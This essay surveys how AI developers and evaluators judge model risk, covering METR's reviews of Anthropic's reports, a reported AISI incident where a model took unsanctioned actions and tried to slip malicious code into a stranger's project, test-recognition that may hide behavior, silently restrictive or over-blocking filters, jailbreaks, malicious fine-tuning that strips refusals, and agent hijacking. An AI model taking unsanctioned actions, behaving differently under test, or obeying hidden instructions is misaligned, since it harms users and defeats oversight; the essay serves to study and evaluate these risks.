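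METR (2026) raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the alignment assessment might have been less sensitive than it looked, because the model could recognize tests. Anthropic's August report lists limitations of its argument, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that some harmful behavior may appear only in contexts that are harder to find than expected.

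METR reviewed the August argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

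That doubt matters more for future models than for the ones under review, because a method can correctly rate a safe model as low risk and still fail to detect the danger in a riskier one. If Anthropic's methods would also have rated a riskier model "low", then the rating for the reviewed models came mostly from the reviewers' knowledge of what those models could do.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring, one of the defenses, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

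The July incident at AISI fits the view that Mythos 5's disposition was not the main protection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the 21% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The incident does show that Anthropic's alignment training had not reliably prevented such actions, and that the harm depended partly on how well the model carried them out.

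### How long limited ability can serve as evidence

Jurkovic and colleagues' main reason for agreeing amounts to an inability safety case. Such a case is especially useful when nobody can be sure of a model's aims, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its aims. But the case holds only until a more capable model arrives, and evaluators need tests hard enough to show the limits of a model's abilities.

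Such tests are running out. Before Mythos 5's release in June, METR gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. The tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. That judgment relied partly on background information from Anthropic, and METR said a more confident one would require more time, tests and information.

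METR's next survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low for Anthropic's models of mid-July, but they think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer whose safety case relies on its models' limited ability needs that warning early, because it has to build a different safety case before the old one fails.

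Ajeya Cotra, who also works on METR's investigations, doubts that formal safety cases are the right next step. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it and other companies can copy what works.

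This objection is stronger against safety cases about misalignment than against those about misuse, where others can at least repeat a red team's measurement of hours spent. But even for misalignment, setting out each claim separately is useful whether or not anyone verifies them all. Jurkovic and colleagues could accept Anthropic's conclusion and reject much of the support for it, which would have been harder if the company had published only the word "low".

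## What each standard implies for releasing a model

A safety case supports a particular form of release, and a model that is safe enough for one form may not be for another. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to vetted customers, try it on a small share of users, sell access to everyone, or publish the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download. With each step, the developer usually knows less about who is using the model and has less control over its use. It can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

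Typical behavior is a good guide to whether an update serves most users. Developers can measure it well with a staged rollout, widening access as long as the failure rates they observe are acceptable. This works for failures that are common enough to notice and mild enough that users can tolerate a few before developers fix the cause.

For rarer failures, the developer also has to decide how many requests to allow. By the rule of three, n clean tests leave room for a failure rate of about 3/n. If the developer will accept at most H expected failures in the next stage of a rollout, that stage should contain no more than

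V = H × n/3

requests. With 300,000 clean tests and H at 10, the next stage can have 1 million requests. If monitoring finds no failures there, the developer has 1.3 million clean results and can allow another 4.3 million requests. The sixth stage could have more than a billion. This assumes that monitoring catches every failure and that later users send the same kinds of requests as earlier ones. It also assumes the developer can afford to see some failures. If one would be a disaster and H is 0.001, the next stage could have only 100 requests.

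To guard against deliberate misuse, the developer needs to know how hard an attack is and how to make it harder. Restricted access keeps most attackers away from the model, bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks before criminals use them, and fast patching shortens the time for which a jailbreak works. These measures would not satisfy the strictest standard, which, taken literally, forbids release unless the developer removes the dangerous capability itself.

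### One model sold as two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they are one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is available to all users, while organizations with beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In most applications, a weaker model answers flagged requests (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology), according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

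Anthropic judged how dangerous Mythos could be by testing what people could do with it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it.

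The case for releasing a public version depends on how hard it is to jailbreak. When Anthropic launched the first of these pairs in June, it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed instead to make any remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before people used them at scale. An outside bounty program had found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI had made progress toward one in a brief trial. Anthropic also began keeping traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class. The model's abilities hadn't shrunk since then, so the decision depended on the new safeguards.

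Vetting users gives Mythos a protection that an ordinary chatbot lacks. An attacker has to deceive the people who check applications, or steal an approved account, before trying any prompts on it. But vetting does not protect against the model's own conduct. AISI was an authorized tester when Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project.

The US government's restriction of Fable 5 in June came closer to the strictest standard. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku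 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new and was a poor reason to withdraw the model. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but others can check it by giving those models the same task.

Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
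- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easy it is to find or obtain

The last two criteria resemble the Common Criteria scores for smart cards. The others measure what the attacker gains, which matters more for a general-purpose model because many forbidden outputs are useless or freely available. The proposal does not yet settle how much each criterion should count.

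### The price of strict safeguards

A strict filter mostly stops people who mean no harm, because they far outnumber those who do. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block a margin of requests that are probably benign, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material.

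At its launch, Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct interventions, so mistaken ones affected an even smaller share. But some users were affected far more than others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology student could trigger the filter all day while most programmers never saw it. In August, an update cut biology interventions by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork benefited most. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

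The company says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filter. That would have placed a small burden on every customer, whereas the release it chose places most of the burden on biologists. Access to Mythos reduces that burden for biologists who qualify, but when Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of US organizations could use it.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in the company's coding product than under the previous safeguards. This is partly because Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities, though not writing code to exploit them. The filters can also lower the quality of permitted work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The gap between the 5.2 models on a different benchmark, which tests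 scientific tasks, was 0.7 percentage points and could easily be chance.

Fable 5 at first restricted help with building advanced language models without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that the company later apologized and made the safeguard visible. Even such a small share of traffic can include a large share of AI developers' requests, and developers who don't know about the restriction are left wondering why their results are poor.

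The filters cause most of these drawbacks. Anthropic found that the Fable 5 model itself very rarely over-refuses (declines harmless requests). A developer can therefore loosen a filter for vetted users without retraining the model.

### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI had none of these remedies available when it prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone who downloads a model can train its refusals away, so the released version's refusal rate is poor evidence of what people will be able to do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

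*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss before releasing it. The researchers assumed a technically expert adversary who could spend at least $1 million on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy of gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to 0% without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to the web, and another in cybersecurity, on 264 hacking puzzles.

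On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. An evaluator who had tested only the released version would have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge. The trained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The researchers compared the biology version of gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

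The cybersecurity training barely helped. In simulated computer networks, every model tested failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker working at home to find flaws in published code might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

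According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether malicious training could bring the model up to the High threshold, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI released the model after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that it had not reached the threshold. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the same level.

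This is the attack-cost standard with a very large budget, and the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues point out that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and anyone can apply a better method to the same weights years later. But the tests probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because the rival open models did not get the same malicious training.

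Comparing a release only with existing models misses risk that builds up over successive releases, however thorough the testing. If ten open models in succession each raise the best score by 3 points, the best score rises by 30 points, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk too.

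OpenAI had also tried to remove some of the capability from gpt-oss by filtering hazardous material from its training data and roughly halving the amount drawn from several biology datasets. The effect was hard to detect. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests once its refusals had been trained away. More thorough removal may work better. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) notes that filtering has sometimes kept risks down in language models even after some malicious training, and tests whether it does the same in models that work on biological sequences.

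Other developers have adopted OpenAI's method. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes malicious training of variants of the company's Inkling models. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argued that leading developers should have to run such tests before any open release. It also proposed testing other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another, and reported that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range of alterations.

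### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

Companies and governments face a related decision about models that others have already released. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

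NIST's announcement gives no rates for the same requests without a jailbreak, but a later test shows how little a buyer might learn from them. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked 100% of plainly worded harmful requests, but under attack it failed 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. A buyer who had tried only plain requests would have concluded that its safeguards were perfect.

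CAISI's figures come from an attack that takes very little effort, so the 8% doesn't show how well the American models would resist a more determined attacker. The comparison may also be uneven. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran models from local copies of their weights. That is possible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic have never published the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI must have used those through the companies' own services, where extra safeguards may have helped them resist the attack.

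A criminal who downloads DeepSeek's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, so the 94% figure matters mainly to businesses that build the model into products for the public. Those businesses should worry at least as much about hijacking, in which a stranger hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on the American models. A business running the model wants to keep its safeguards working, so robustness is worth having even in an open model.

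CAISI has since improved its hijacking test. When it assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, it used a separate set of cases to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model.

CAISI's later evaluations also cover capability at some length. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. The most recent evaluation, which is preliminary, covers Kimi K3, also a Chinese open-weight model. TechInformed reports that when US and UK agencies tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone directed it and gave it network access. NIST cautions that its own estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber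 ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

If open models stay about eight months behind, restricting a closed model delays the spread of its abilities by only about that long.

### What European rules ask for

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as from proper use. The Act defines such misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from human behavior, or interaction with other systems, that the provider could reasonably foresee. This standard covers more than typical behavior but does not require a system to withstand every possible misuse. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amending package, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to December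 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The separate rules on liability after release will apply long before then.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. It covers models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, even if the provider publishes the weights. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

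The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, with further training if necessary, and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Safeguards must withstand attack well enough for the way the provider releases the model. The Code therefore judges capability by the most a model can be induced to do, and safeguards by how much effort it takes to defeat them. It sets no minimum for that effort in hours or dollars, and signatories define for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed.

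Since December 2, 2026, a newer and stricter EU rule has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit content about people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Its effect will depend largely on how regulators treat a system that produces such material only for a very determined user.

### Insults, medical advice and a biological weapon

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and its developer is worried about three kinds of output.

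| | Insults | Bad medical advice | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user want the output? | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Harm from one failure | Small | Occasionally fatal | Possibly catastrophic |
| Fitting standard | Typical behavior | Rare behavior at scale | Behavior reachable with effort |

If the chatbot insults a user without provocation in one conversation in 100,000, that makes 100 insults a day across 10 million conversations. The developer can compare this rate with the previous version's and fix the problem in the next update. Someone who works for an hour to make the chatbot insult them wanted the insult, so a red team's success at this is no reason to delay a release. The developer should be stricter about messages that a user plans to send to somebody else, because that person hasn't chosen to take part.

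Medical advice needs more testing. If 500,000 conversations a day concern medicines and the model recommends a dangerous dose in one in a million of them, about 180 people a year will receive such advice. A test of 10,000 questions would almost certainly miss the problem, and the developer would need about 3 million clean tests to rule out a higher rate. The developer could avoid the risk by refusing every question about medicines, but that would leave more than 180 million questions a year unanswered, some of them from people who can't easily see a doctor. It would do better to find the drugs and wordings that cause most of the errors.

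On most days, perhaps none of the 10 million conversations comes from someone trying to build a biological weapon, so the average failure rate would be zero however weak the safeguards were. The developer has to ask how long the few people who might try would need to get past the safeguards, and how much the model would add to their chances of success, as in the uplift estimate. For a hosted model, safeguards that take a long time to break may be enough when combined with monitoring and fast repairs. A developer that plans to publish the weights can't count on any of these, and has to judge the model by what it can do after malicious training.

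A single jailbreak might get a chatbot to produce an insult, a wrong drug dose, and accurate help with a weapon. The insult would do little harm, and someone who had tricked the chatbot into recommending the wrong dose would have little reason to trust the advice. The help with a weapon would justify switching the model off until the developer had fixed the safeguard.
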